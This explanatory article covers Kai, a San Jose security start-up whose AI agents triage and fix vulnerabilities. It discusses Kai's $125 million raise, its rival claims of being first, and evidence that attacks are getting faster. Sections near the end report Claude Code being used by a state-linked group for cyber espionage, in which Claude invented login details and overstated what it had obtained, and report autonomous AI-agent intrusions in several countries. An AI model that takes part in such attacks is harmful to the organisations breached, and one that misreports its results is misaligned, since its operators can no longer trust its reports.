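# Kai, the cybersecurity company that raised $125 million for AI agents

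## The company and what it announced in March 2026

Kai is a cybersecurity company in San Jose, California. It sells software that works out which security weaknesses at a large organisation are real and then helps to fix them. The software uses AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out one step after another, using other software, until it reaches a goal. Galina Antova and Damiano Bolzoni founded the company in 2025 and ran it in stealth, without announcing a product or its funding, until March 10, 2026. That day, Kai (2026) announced $125 million from Evolution Equity Partners, the lead investor, together with N47 and strategic investors it did not name. The sum covers seed and Series A rounds, according to Kovacs in *Kai Emerges From Stealth With $125M in Funding for AI Platform*.

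Kai described a single platform for threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), managing security weaknesses, and detecting and responding to attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity startup Kai raises $125M to build agent-driven AI security platform* (2026) describes agents that read data from a customer's networks, cloud services and security tools, and that can isolate a machine or revoke a login without waiting for a person. Kai eventually wants to become the "operating system" for every security and IT function in a company.

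Several other companies use the name. Kodem and Dria each have an unrelated product called Kai, and Kong, which makes software for connecting programs to one another, has one called KAi. CodeX TechIndex's *KAI Agentic* describes a London firm whose software analyses leases.

### The founders and industrial security

Both founders have backgrounds in securing operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as pipelines, factories and power plants. Antova worked at IBM and then led industrial security services at Siemens, according to SC Media's *Galina Antova*. In 2014 she co-founded Claroty with Amir Zilberstein and Benny Porat, according to Team8, the Israeli firm that set Claroty up. She was chief business development officer when Claroty came out of stealth with $32 million (Claroty, 2016).

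Industrial equipment is hard to protect. Zilberstein, then Claroty's chief executive, pointed out at the launch that the equipment's designers had put safety and resilience far ahead of security, and that businesses were now connecting it to their office networks. The usual security methods also work poorly on it. An office security tool typically sends a machine queries and collects the answers, but a factory controller may be built to handle only a few kinds of message, and an unfamiliar one can make it malfunction. SiliconANGLE's *Industrial cybersecurity startup Claroty nabs $150M funding round* (2026) describes two ways Claroty deals with this. Its software can imitate the traffic a device normally receives, or it can avoid contacting the device and read the backup copies of its settings that engineers keep on their workstations. Either way, it builds an inventory of the equipment and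 flags problems such as outdated firmware or passwords in plain text.

Kai's launch release called Claroty a $3 billion company. In January 2026, Kovacs noted in *Claroty Raises $150 Million in Series F Funding* that Claroty had never publicly confirmed a valuation. Claroty did confirm that its value had risen 80% since March 2024, when press reports put it at $2.5 billion. An 80% rise from $2.5 billion would give $4.5 billion, so at least one of the published estimates is wrong. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented the lead investor in the Series F round, put the value at more than $3 billion, which makes Kai's figure look fair and possibly low.

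Bolzoni's earlier company, SecurityMatters, was smaller and more academic. A professor and two PhD students spun it out of a Dutch university in 2009, according to *Network Monitoring of Industrial Control Systems* (2019), the abstract of a keynote lecture by one of the founders. ARC Advisory Group reports that the company's software passively monitored traffic between machines on industrial networks, identified the devices present, and checked the traffic against a library of more than 1,600 signs of an attack on industrial systems. Customers did not have to install anything on the equipment itself. The American company Forescout bought SecurityMatters for about $113 million. Security Boulevard's *ForeScout Acquires SecurityMatters for IoT Security* (2018) presented the sale as a move from ordinary IT into industrial equipment.

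This history shaped Kai's pitch. In 2016 Antova promoted Claroty as a place where IT and OT teams, which had little in common, could work towards shared goals. Ten years later she told Kovacs that Kai was doing the same "at a larger scale" with security, engineering and IT. But the earlier companies mostly sold visibility, and SecurityMatters in particular advertised that it never touched the machines. Kai is selling agents that act, which is a considerable step in a plant where an unexpected query can upset a controller.

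### One weakness on its way through a company

Suppose a drug manufacturer tracks shipments with a web application that includes a free software component for reading image files. Someone discovers that a specially made image lets an outsider run commands on any server that opens it with this component. The flaw is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could use.

That night a scanner at the manufacturer compares the components on each server with a catalogue of known vulnerabilities and finds a match. The match is on a name and a version number, and the scanner has not attacked anything, so its report, called a finding, is a suspicion about one piece of software on one machine.

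The next morning the finding joins a queue, and eventually a security analyst opens it. She checks whether the shipping application ever accepts images from outside, whether anyone can reach the server from the internet, and whether the supplier has already repaired the component without changing its version number. If any of these checks shows that an attack could not work, the finding is a false positive and she closes it. If the weakness is real, she decides how urgent it is compared with the rest of the queue. This sorting is called triage. In *Kai delivers preemptive exposure management with Claude*, a case study by Anthropic, which supplies Kai with AI models, Bolzoni says a skilled analyst can complete 10 to 20 thorough investigations a day, and that Kai's customers had millions of findings waiting. At that rate, a single million would keep a hundred analysts busy for between two and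 five years. In practice, security teams investigate only the findings that look most severe, and some of those they leave are dangerous.

The analyst cannot repair the server herself, because it belongs to someone else. The company's inventory lists a team that no longer exists as the owner. After a few messages she finds the engineer now responsible and opens a ticket. He discovers that the new version of the component breaks label printing, works around the problem, tests the result and installs it in the next maintenance window. This step, called remediation, removes the weakness with a patch, a changed setting or a block. A second scan confirms that the flaw is gone. The process took five weeks, of which perhaps a day was actual work, and the server was open to attack throughout.

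Exposure management is the repeated cycle of finding, ranking, confirming and fixing weaknesses. Vendors also sell it as Continuous Threat Exposure Management, or CTEM.

### Kai's argument, and what its agents are for

Kai's founders attribute most of those five weeks to how companies have organised security. Each new kind of threat produced a new kind of product, with its own data and specialists, and a weakness has to pass from one to the next. N47's *Operating at the speed of AI* (2026), which explains why the firm invested in Kai, gives the example of a flaw that one team finds in an application and then hands to a security operations team with different tools. Antova told Cybercrime Magazine that Fortune 500 companies have 80 to 120 security tools on average. People carry the information between them, and Kai holds that this is now too slow against attackers who use AI. Bolzoni thinks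 that adding AI to each tool would not help much, because the gaps between the tools would remain, and that one system should therefore do the work from start to finish.

An agent that receives the finding about the shipping server might look up the server in the inventory, see that it faces the internet, decide on that basis to read the application's code, discover that customers can upload images, and then draft the repair. A conventional script would run the same checks on the server in the same order every time, and a chatbot would answer the analyst's questions and leave the rest to her. The industry calls software that works like the agent "agentic", though vendors use the word loosely. For example, the definition that another security start-up gave in SiliconANGLE's *New 7AI platform deploys autonomous AI agents to streamline security operations* (2025) includes programs that follow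 predefined rules.

Kai's case is strongest for investigating problems and finding who owns them, where most of the delay is waiting for somebody to look something up. It is weaker at the end of the process, because an update still has to wait for a maintenance window and leave the label printer working. The claim about replacing fragmented tools also needs some qualification. Anthropic says Kai's platform draws on a customer's scanners, logs, inventories and threat feeds, and SiliconANGLE reported that it acts through the security systems already in place. A new customer would therefore keep many of its tools, but its staff would do much less of the work of passing information between them. Kai has since begun to offer some of those tools' functions itself. In November 2026 it added external attack surface management, the search for whatever a company has exposed to the internet (Kai, 2026).

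In a survey that Kai published in July 2026, 35% of organisations described their handling of vulnerabilities as mostly or primarily machine-led, SecurityInfoWatch reported. The remaining majority are potential customers for Kai, although a vendor's survey is weak evidence of the size of its own market.

Kai's agents do security work, while companies such as Zenity, in Tel Aviv, sell products that secure the agents their customers use for other tasks, such as answering support requests. Zenity's software watches what an agent does and can block or alter an action that departs from the agent's purpose, according to *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round* (Gordon, 2026). Both kinds of business use almost the same vocabulary, and Zenity raised the same amount as Kai five months later, so the two companies are easy to confuse. They are not direct competitors on this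 description, and a company that let Kai's agents change its servers might well want something like Zenity's product to watch them.

### The claim to be first

In March 2026 Kai presented its product as the first agentic platform for cybersecurity, with AI that could reason and act by itself "at machine speed". But 7AI, a Boston start-up set up in 2024 by two founders of the security company Cybereason, had launched what it called the industry's first agentic security platform on February 5, 2025. According to the announcement, carried in CIO Influence's *7AI Launches Agentic Security Platform*, dozens of companies had the product in live use. By Kai's own account, its programmers wrote their first line of code around May 2025. On the plain meaning of "agentic security platform", 7AI was therefore selling one before Kai started writing its own.

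7AI began at a different point in the process. Its agents investigated alerts, the signals that an attack may be under way, whereas Kai's best-documented work concerns weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. In 2026, 7AI's ambition was still a "full operating system" for the security operations centre, the team that handles alerts, according to CRN's *How 7AI Is Rebuilding The SOC Around Agentic AI*. Kai might make the narrower claim that it was the first to combine the two kinds of work, but public evidence for it is limited. Anthropic's case study describes only exposure management, and in it Antova speaks of expansion beyond that cycle as part of the company's roadmap. The launch release listed detection and response as parts of the platform, but they have no comparable public account.

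Kai later changed the wording. When it appointed a chief revenue officer (CIO Influence, *Kai Names Nick Degnan Chief Revenue Officer*), it claimed the first such platform to carry out security work "end-to-end". This again conflicts with an earlier claim by 7AI. Before the Black Hat conference in August 2025, 7AI (2025) had announced the first platform to take an alert through investigation to a customer-authorised repair. Cantina (2026) came out of stealth in July with what it called the first "community-powered" agentic security platform. It is best to read "first" in this market as advertising and to judge Kai on what its software does.

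### Early customers and the Chevron programme

When it launched, ten months after writing its first code, Kai reported multiple large customers and seven-figure bookings. It said its users were in energy, pharmaceuticals, the car industry and hospitality, but did not name them. This is normal in security, where customers may not want attackers to know what they run, but it means outsiders cannot ask those customers how well the product works. The later reports of demand also come from the company. In *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months* (Alspach, 2026), Antova called the response from partners in Kai's first year on the market "phenomenal".

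Chevron is the only large company Kai named. Kai completed the Catalyst Program run by Chevron Technology Ventures, the oil company's venture capital arm. In its release, Kai presented this as evidence of the platform's capabilities and its ability to deliver results in a demanding environment.

Catalyst is an accelerator that Chevron (2017) set up to help early-stage companies whose technology could benefit the oil and gas industry. Its areas of interest included IT software from the beginning. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), two of the first participants made pipeline sensors and could draw money as they completed milestones. In JPT's *Key Insights From Chevron Technology Ventures on Its 25-Year Journey*, Jim Gable, the president of Chevron Technology Ventures, said the program takes on the earliest companies, some with only an idea, and gives them perhaps $100,000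 to $300,000 to reach a milestone. That milestone can be technical, or it can be forming the company or showing that a potential customer is interested.

Kai's graduation therefore shows that people at a large energy company took an interest in the product and that Kai met the programme's goals, though it did not disclose what its own were. Completing Catalyst is not a security certification, and it does not establish how often the agents are right or whether Chevron uses them. Gable's figures for the venture arm's main portfolio give some idea of how often companies become Chevron suppliers. Chevron had tried the technology of about 80% of the more than 140 companies in which the arm had invested, and roughly half of those it tried became suppliers to some degree.

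## How the $125 million was raised and what it implies

A start-up usually sells shares to investors in stages. The first sizeable sale, the seed round, pays for a small team to build a product and find out whether anybody wants it. The Series A normally follows once the start-up has a working product and a few customers, and pays for turning that product into a business. Each round has its own price per share, which tends to rise from one round to the next because later investors take less risk.

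Kai's $125 million is the total of its seed round and Series A, so calling the whole amount a Series A would overstate that round. The company has not disclosed the split. In its essay on the deal, N47 mentions its "inception-stage investment" in Kai, so at least one backer invested near the beginning, before there was much of a product to inspect. Kai had probably spent some of the money by the time it announced the total. Companies in stealth often wait until launch to announce their early rounds as a single, larger number.

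### Who invested

Evolution Equity Partners, which specialises in cybersecurity, was the lead investor, so it would normally have negotiated the price and terms, and the others would have joined on the same terms. In April 2024, the firm announced that it had raised a $1.1 billion fund, which it called the largest ever dedicated to cybersecurity, and that it was looking for investments of between $20 million and $150 million (Evolution Equity Partners, 2024).

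Those numbers partly explain the size of Kai's round. If a firm of about 30 people put $5 million into each company, it would need to find and look after 220 companies to use up the fund. It has to make large investments, so a young company that takes its money will tend to raise a lot. Kai has not said which Evolution fund invested, or how much, but even the whole $125 million would have been about 11% of the 2024 fund and within the firm's stated range.

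A specialist security investor can probably judge a security product better than a general technology investor, but it also has reason to back several companies in one market. Evolution's earlier investments include Torq, which sells software that automates the work of security teams, and Pentera, which tests companies' defences by attacking them. Backing Kai therefore doesn't mean Evolution expects it to beat every competitor.

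N47, formerly Next47, belongs to Siemens, the German industrial group. Siemens' *next47* announced that the company would set up the unit in October 2016 with €1 billion for the first five years. The number comes from 1847, the year Siemens was founded. According to Global Venturing's *Goette gets out of Siemens after nearly 30 years*, Next47 later tried to distance itself somewhat from Siemens' business units and became an "evergreen" fund, which can reinvest its profits. The shorter name removed the most obvious reminder of Siemens, but the tie remains. Preqin's *N47*, an entry in a database of investment firms, describes it as the investment arm of Siemens, and in November 2026 Siemens' web address for venture capital displayed N47's home page.

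Antova had dealt with this group long before Kai, first as a Siemens employee. In June 2018, Next47 joined Claroty's $60 million Series B round. T.J. Rylander, the partner who spoke for Next47 in the announcement by Claroty (2018), was still writing for N47 in October 2026. N47 says it had a "front-row seat" at Claroty and that founders of this calibre change how it thinks about investing early.

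N47's record suggests that this is more than flattery. Its home page, *Product First*, features six companies, including the drone maker Skydio and the data company VAST Data. N47 first invested in three of them at Series A, one at Series B and two at Series C. It backed Kai earlier than any of these. N47 also cites Kai's progress with customers as proof that the timing was right, but that progress came after it first invested, when it had to base its decision mainly on Antova and Bolzoni.

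The remaining money came from "strategic investors", a term that generally refers to companies that invest partly to help their own business, for instance by securing a supplier or learning about a technology. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial control equipment, was one such investor in Claroty's 2018 round. It had been Claroty's partner since 2016 and used Claroty's technology in a monitoring service that it sold to customers. Frank Kulaszewicz, a senior vice president at Rockwell, called the investment a "logical extension" of that partnership.

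A strategic investor's backing can be better evidence for a product than a venture fund's, because the strategic investor may have tried the product in its own operations. Kai has not named its strategic investors, so outsiders can't tell whether they use the platform. It also matters whether any of them are among Kai's first customers, because a company that partly owns Kai has a financial reason to buy its software, apart from how well it works.

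### What Kai might be worth

Kai did not publish a valuation in March 2026. The company database Dealroom lists $500 million, but neither Kai nor its investors have publicly confirmed it. That is exactly four times the amount raised, so the figure may well be a rule-of-thumb estimate that assumes investors bought a quarter of the company, rather than an agreed price.

If $500 million is nevertheless roughly right, the investors' share depends on whether that figure includes the new money. A "post-money" valuation includes it, so $125 million buys 125/500, or 25%, of the company. A "pre-money" valuation leaves it out, so the company is worth $625 million after the investment and the investors' share is 125/625, or 20%.

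Both calculations assume that all the money came in at one price, which is unlikely for two rounds. If Kai had raised $25 million in its seed round at a post-money valuation of $100 million, the seed investors would have bought 25% of the company. If it had then raised $100 million in its Series A at a post-money valuation of $500 million, the new investors would have received 20%, diluting the seed investors to 20%. Together the two groups would own 40%. These amounts are invented, since the split between the rounds is undisclosed, but with a low seed valuation the founders could have given up far more of the company than the $500 million figure implies.

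Other deals show that the size of a round is a poor predictor of valuation. Eight days after Kai's launch, Xbow, whose AI software probes applications for weaknesses, announced a $120 million round at a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Security Startup Xbow Now Valued at More Than $1 Billion* (2026). Its new investors received less than 12% of the company. In July, Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026) listed a $30 million investment in Twenty, a cyber warfare start-up, at a valuation of $1.2 billion, or 2.5% of the company. The rule of thumb would have valued Twenty at $120 million, a tenth of its actual valuation.

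Kai could therefore be worth much more or less than $500 million. It is probably worth less than $1 billion, because start-ups usually announce valuations that high.

### The sales figure

Kai described its early sales in two ways in its launch release. In the headline, it wrote of "seven-figure bookings" in the first ten months, which means at least $1 million and less than $10 million. Further down, it wrote of "more than seven figures in bookings", which, taken literally, means at least $10 million. SiliconANGLE repeated the second phrase.

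The headline is the safer reading. "More than seven figures" is a common way of saying "more than a million", and a company with $10 million of bookings would have had good reason to put "eight-figure" at the top of its release. Kai had raised about $125 for each dollar of bookings if they were close to $1 million, or about $12.50 if they were close to $10 million. On Dealroom's valuation, the company would be worth between 50 and 500 times its bookings.

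Bookings are the value of signed contracts, and they can be much larger than revenue. A three-year, $3 million contract adds the full $3 million to bookings at signing, but only about $1 million to each year's revenue. Kai has not published the length of its contracts. If bookings from its "multiple large customers" totaled near the bottom of the range, each was paying a few hundred thousand dollars at most. For a Fortune 500 company, that is closer to the price of a trial than to the cost of replacing a department's tools.

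None of this is unusual for such a young company. Large businesses often take most of a year to approve a new security supplier, and Kai signed several large customers while it was still writing the product. But the bookings cannot explain the investment. Richard Seewald, Evolution's managing partner, said in the release that enterprises were "moving quickly" to adopt Kai. He and the other backers invested mostly because they expected many more to do so.

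### How the round compares

Kai raised a lot for a company that had just launched, even in a busy market. Among the security start-ups Kovacs listed below his report on Kai, Gambit Security had come out of stealth with $61 million and Venice Security with $33 million. Kai also raised more in about a year than the $93 million Claroty had raised in total by June 2018, four years after its founding.

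The table sets Kai beside other companies that sell AI for security work.

| Company | Announced | Stage | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7AI | December 2025 | Series A | $130 million |
| Kai | March 10, 2026 | Seed and Series A together | $125 million |
| Xbow | March 18, 2026 | Later round | $120 million |
| Tenex | March 31, 2026 | Later round | $250 million |
| Artemis | April 15, 2026 | Launch funding, including a Series A | $70 million |
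| Neo | July 2026 | Seed and Series A together | $100 million |

Neo, a Boston company, is the closest match to Kai because it also combined two rounds and announced them on leaving stealth. *Artemis raises $70M to help fight AI-powered attacks with AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the venture firm Felicis led the Series A of Artemis, another newcomer. 7AI raised slightly more in its Series A alone than Kai did in total, so its round at that stage was larger however Kai's money was divided. Tenex had raised money before, and Bloomberg's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026) put its valuation at more than $1 billion. Horizon3.ai has also raised $250 million, and Corma raised $60 million and then another $125 million.

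Kai's round was therefore near the top of the range for a new company, but other start-ups in the field were soon raising money too. Momentum Cyber's *Investors Back Battle-Tested Cyber Execs* counts 79 funding rounds for AI security start-ups in the first half of 2026, or about three a week. With so much money available to the whole field, a large round is weaker evidence that investors saw something special in one company.

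### What investors see in repeat founders

Many of the largest early rounds, including Kai's, went to people who had built security companies before. Neo's founders include two former leaders of SentinelOne. Momentum Cyber, which advises on deals in the industry, also points to Lior Div of 7AI and to Eric Foster of Cyderes, who went on to start Tenex.

Eric McAlpine, Momentum's chief executive, says investors trust such founders because of their track record, and that relationships from a first or second company speed up the next one. This is plausible in cybersecurity, because the product needs access to a customer's most sensitive systems, and a chief information security officer is more likely to try a product from somebody whose last one worked. Kai's quick start with large customers could be an example, although it is unclear whether they chose Kai for its software or for its founders'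 reputation.

Research on start-ups supports a modest version of the argument. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2010) found that venture-backed founders who had already taken a company public had about a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, against roughly 20% for first-time founders. The economists suggested that part of the advantage comes from reputation, because suppliers and customers are more willing to commit to a founder they expect to succeed.

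An increase from 20% to 30% is valuable to an investor with dozens of companies, but less reassuring to a customer that depends on one of them, since most of the experienced founders in the study did not repeat their success. The study also counted an earlier company as a success only if it went public. SecurityMatters never did, and Claroty had not by January 2026, so by that definition neither of Kai's founders had a previous success. The definition seems too strict for Claroty, given its valuation, but it means the 30% figure cannot simply be applied to Kai.

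The amount raised is an even poorer guide. After the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the research firm Forrester remarked that funding does not indicate the quality of a product. Investors who judge a market correctly can still misjudge the software, and companies spend much of the money on sales. After a large round, though, a supplier can probably pay its staff for the next few years, which matters to customers deciding whether to connect its product to their servers.

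### What the money is for

Kai plans to spend the $125 million on sales and marketing, AI research, and making the platform able to serve more customers. It has appointed a chief revenue officer to run sales. This is a typical hire for a company that has a handful of contracts, most of them probably won by the founders, and now needs a sales force that can win more without the founders' help.

If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space, $125 million would cover a staff of 100 for five years or a staff of 250 for two. Kai must also pay for the AI models its agents use, and that bill grows with every investigation the agents carry out.

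Kai may need to use the money quickly. *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, about which kinds of AI security product will last and which will become features of larger platforms. Kai wants to be one of those platforms. If it remained a tool for sorting scanner reports, a bigger supplier could add the same function to a product that customers already own.

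The investment also limits which outcomes would count as a success. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything from a sale. Kai's terms are private, but under the usual terms a sale for $113 million, the price Forescout paid for SecurityMatters, would leave the founders with nothing and the investors $12 million short. If the investors owned 25% and two later rounds each reduced their share by a fifth, they would end up with 16%. For them to triple their money, Kai would then have to be worth more than $2.3 billion, roughly the value Claroty took about a decade to reach.

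## How AI has changed the speed of attacks

Kai sells its software on the premise that attackers who use AI now move faster than human defenders can respond. Attacks have become faster by several measures, but most of the good evidence that AI is responsible dates from the second half of 2026.

### The exposure window

A company is exposed to a flaw from the day attackers start using it until the day the company removes it. This exposure window equals the time to remediate minus the time to exploit, both counted from the day the flaw became public. If attackers have a working exploit on day 1 and the company installs the patch on day 8, it is exposed for seven days. Halving the patching time to four days cuts the exposure to three days, which is less than half as long. If the exploit does not appear until day 30, both patching times are fast enough.

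The time to exploit can also be negative, because attackers sometimes find a flaw before anyone else knows about it. Such a flaw is called a zero-day. If attacks began seven days before disclosure, a company that patches eight days after disclosure would be exposed for 15 days. Halving its patching time would only reduce that to 11, and even an instant patch would leave it exposed for the first seven. Faster patching is therefore less useful against zero-days than detecting the intruder.

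### How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

Published figures for the time to exploit range from minus seven days to 80 days. The lowest is from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates breaches. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives Mandiant's estimate for 2025, and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security) gives the earlier years. The highest is from VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, and appears in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). The security companies Rapid7 (2026) and CrowdStrike (2026) each published another measure. In the table, CVE is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a proof of concept is a published demonstration that an attack on a flaw can work.

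| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | Release of a patch | First exploitation | Mean of 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, −7 in 2025 |
| Garrity (VulnCheck) | Publication in the CVE catalogue | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Entry on the US government's list of exploited flaws | Median of 8.5 days, falling to 5.0 in 2025 |
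| CrowdStrike | Release of a proof of concept | Exploitation that CrowdStrike observed | 88% within 48 hours in the first half of 2026 |

All four leave out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the great majority. Mandiant's figure is also a mean, so a few extreme cases can change it a lot. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days, even though nine of the ten patches came out before the attacks. VulnCheck's data suggest the real distribution is somewhat like this. In the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws in its data on or before the day of publication, and the rest afterwards.

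VulnCheck's median is high because it includes old flaws. If attackers first use a 2021 flaw in 2026, it counts as about five years. Rapid7 looked at severe flaws that had just become public, which probably explains most of the gap between 80 days and five days. CrowdStrike starts counting only after somebody has shown how to exploit the flaw. It also changed its method in 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), earlier editions of its report counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, while the new one includes automated attacks. Automated attacks can follow publication very quickly, so this change could explain part of any apparent acceleration.

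The breakdown by age in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) suggests that the median fell from 120 days to 80 mostly because old flaws made up less of the total, not because attacks got faster. Attackers had exploited 38% of the flaws within a month of publication in 2025 and 39% in the first half of 2026, while the share of flaws more than a year old fell from 36% to 30%. Garrity also counted roughly 200 newly published flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days, about the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025.

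VulnCheck's data end in June, however, and exploitation seems to have increased over the summer. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. August's count could be a fluke, but one would expect such an increase if attackers had started using AI to find flaws.

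### Defenders have slowed down

The other half of the exposure window, the time defenders take to patch, has been getting longer for reasons that have little to do with attackers' AI. Verizon, the telecommunications company, publishes an annual study of data breaches, and its 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. The median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The 13,000 organisations in the sample had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. Verizon attributes this to the growing number of flaws. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites the study's finding that the median organisation had about 50% more critical vulnerabilities to deal with than the year before.

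Patching therefore became 11 days slower in a year when Mandiant's estimate of the time to exploit fell by six days. The two figures come from different samples, and one is a median and the other a mean, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate of the window. Still, they suggest that slower patching widened it at least as much as faster attacks did.

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) puts more emphasis on AI. Verizon said attackers were using AI to cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours, but acknowledged that its data predated the latest models. The study's firmer finding is that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, which for the first time in its 19 years was more than began with stolen credentials. This supports Kai's decision to start with vulnerabilities, whatever the role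 of AI.

### How fast intruders move once inside

An intruder who gets into one computer usually wants to reach others. CrowdStrike (2026) calls the time this takes "breakout time". It averaged 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year.

At the pace Bolzoni gives, a skilled analyst takes 24 to 48 minutes to investigate one finding from a scanner thoroughly. If an alert about an intruder takes as long, the average intruder, who moves on in half an hour, will often be gone from the first system before the analyst finishes, even if she starts at once. Kai's argument for letting software respond is strong on this point, and it would hold even if the attackers were not using AI.

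CrowdStrike (2026) linked the faster breakouts to AI when it announced its findings, but its average covers all criminal intrusions, so the effect of AI can't be separated from that of better tools, more practice or more stolen passwords. Mandiant measured how long criminal groups that specialise in breaking in take to pass their access to another group, which might deploy ransomware. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. This does not require AI, and hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

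Not all intruders move quickly. In Mandiant's cases, the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, and in espionage cases it was 122 days. Mandiant attributed the vast majority of breaches to ordinary human and organisational failures, and did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

### Attacks in which AI did the work

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described what the company believed was the first large cyberattack carried out without substantial human involvement. A group that Anthropic was highly confident worked for the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them.

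People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude did most of the rest, from examining the victims' systems to sorting the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI performed 80% to 90% of the work. Claude also made mistakes that limited its usefulness to the attackers, such as inventing login details and claiming to have obtained secrets that were in fact public.

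Outsiders can't easily check the 80% to 90% figure, because it rests on Anthropic's own view of how the group used Claude. The figure also depends on what counts as work, since Claude could have made nearly all the requests while people made most of the decisions that mattered, including whom to attack. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is much lower, but still faster than any human hacker.

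A year later, Google reported an attack in which nobody supervised the intrusions. Otto describes a system that could turn a newly published software fix into an attack on websites that had not yet installed it, with no human involvement. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education sites as targets. Google's analysts believe it was the first attack of its kind. They did not name a group, and they called the hackers Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, which is fairly weak evidence of who they were. Somebody still had to build the system and start it, so only the break-ins were fully automated.

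Other reports in the autumn of 2026 concerned less selective attacks. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) describes a campaign against more than 1,200 websites. Roughly one attempt in twelve worked, but some of the successful intrusions cost only about $50, and at that price an attacker can afford to fail often. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks that had triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms.

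Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in late November. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, without major disruption. The Swiss agency had said in an earlier notice that the agents succeeded in every case then known, and it has not explained the change. Victims came forward voluntarily, so the success rate of four in five probably reflects which attacks get noticed and reported more than how good the agents are. Italy's incident response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

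The British agency found that the weaknesses were old ones, such as default passwords and badly configured systems, but that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Time to exploit is a poor measure of this change, because a default password has no disclosure date and no patch. When an agent can try everything cheaply, it is riskier for a company with a long queue of findings to assume that no attacker will bother with the less urgent ones. This strengthens the case for investigating the whole queue, as Kai proposes to do.

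### AI also makes the queue longer

Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and each one they find creates more work for someone. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that the company restricted access to it. Anthropic offered the model to a group of large technology companies through Project Glasswing so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

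Mythos had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap* (Goldman, 2026) reports that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched a week after the announcement. This was partly because the software makers had only recently learned of many of them. But progress over the following months was hard to see. Of the 23,019 findings Anthropic reported in May, Garrity could connect only 126, about 0.5%, to published CVE entries when he reviewed the first half of the year, and he knew of one that attackers had used.

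These numbers show how far discovery has outpaced the public process through which customers learn what to repair. They don't show how many flaws are now fixed, because a CVE entry is not a patch and software makers sometimes repair a flaw without publishing an entry. Garrity criticized Anthropic for never expanding its public ledger of findings beyond the original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 had passed the disclosure deadline in the company's own policy.

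A single disclosure can produce many findings inside a large company. If 126 new CVEs each affected a program installed on 200 of its machines, its scanners would produce 25,200 new findings. Glasswing is only one source of disclosures. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by mid-May, disclosures for the year to date had risen 563% for Google's Chrome browser and 157% for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Across all software, 45% more CVEs were published in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of exploited flaws rose only 10%.

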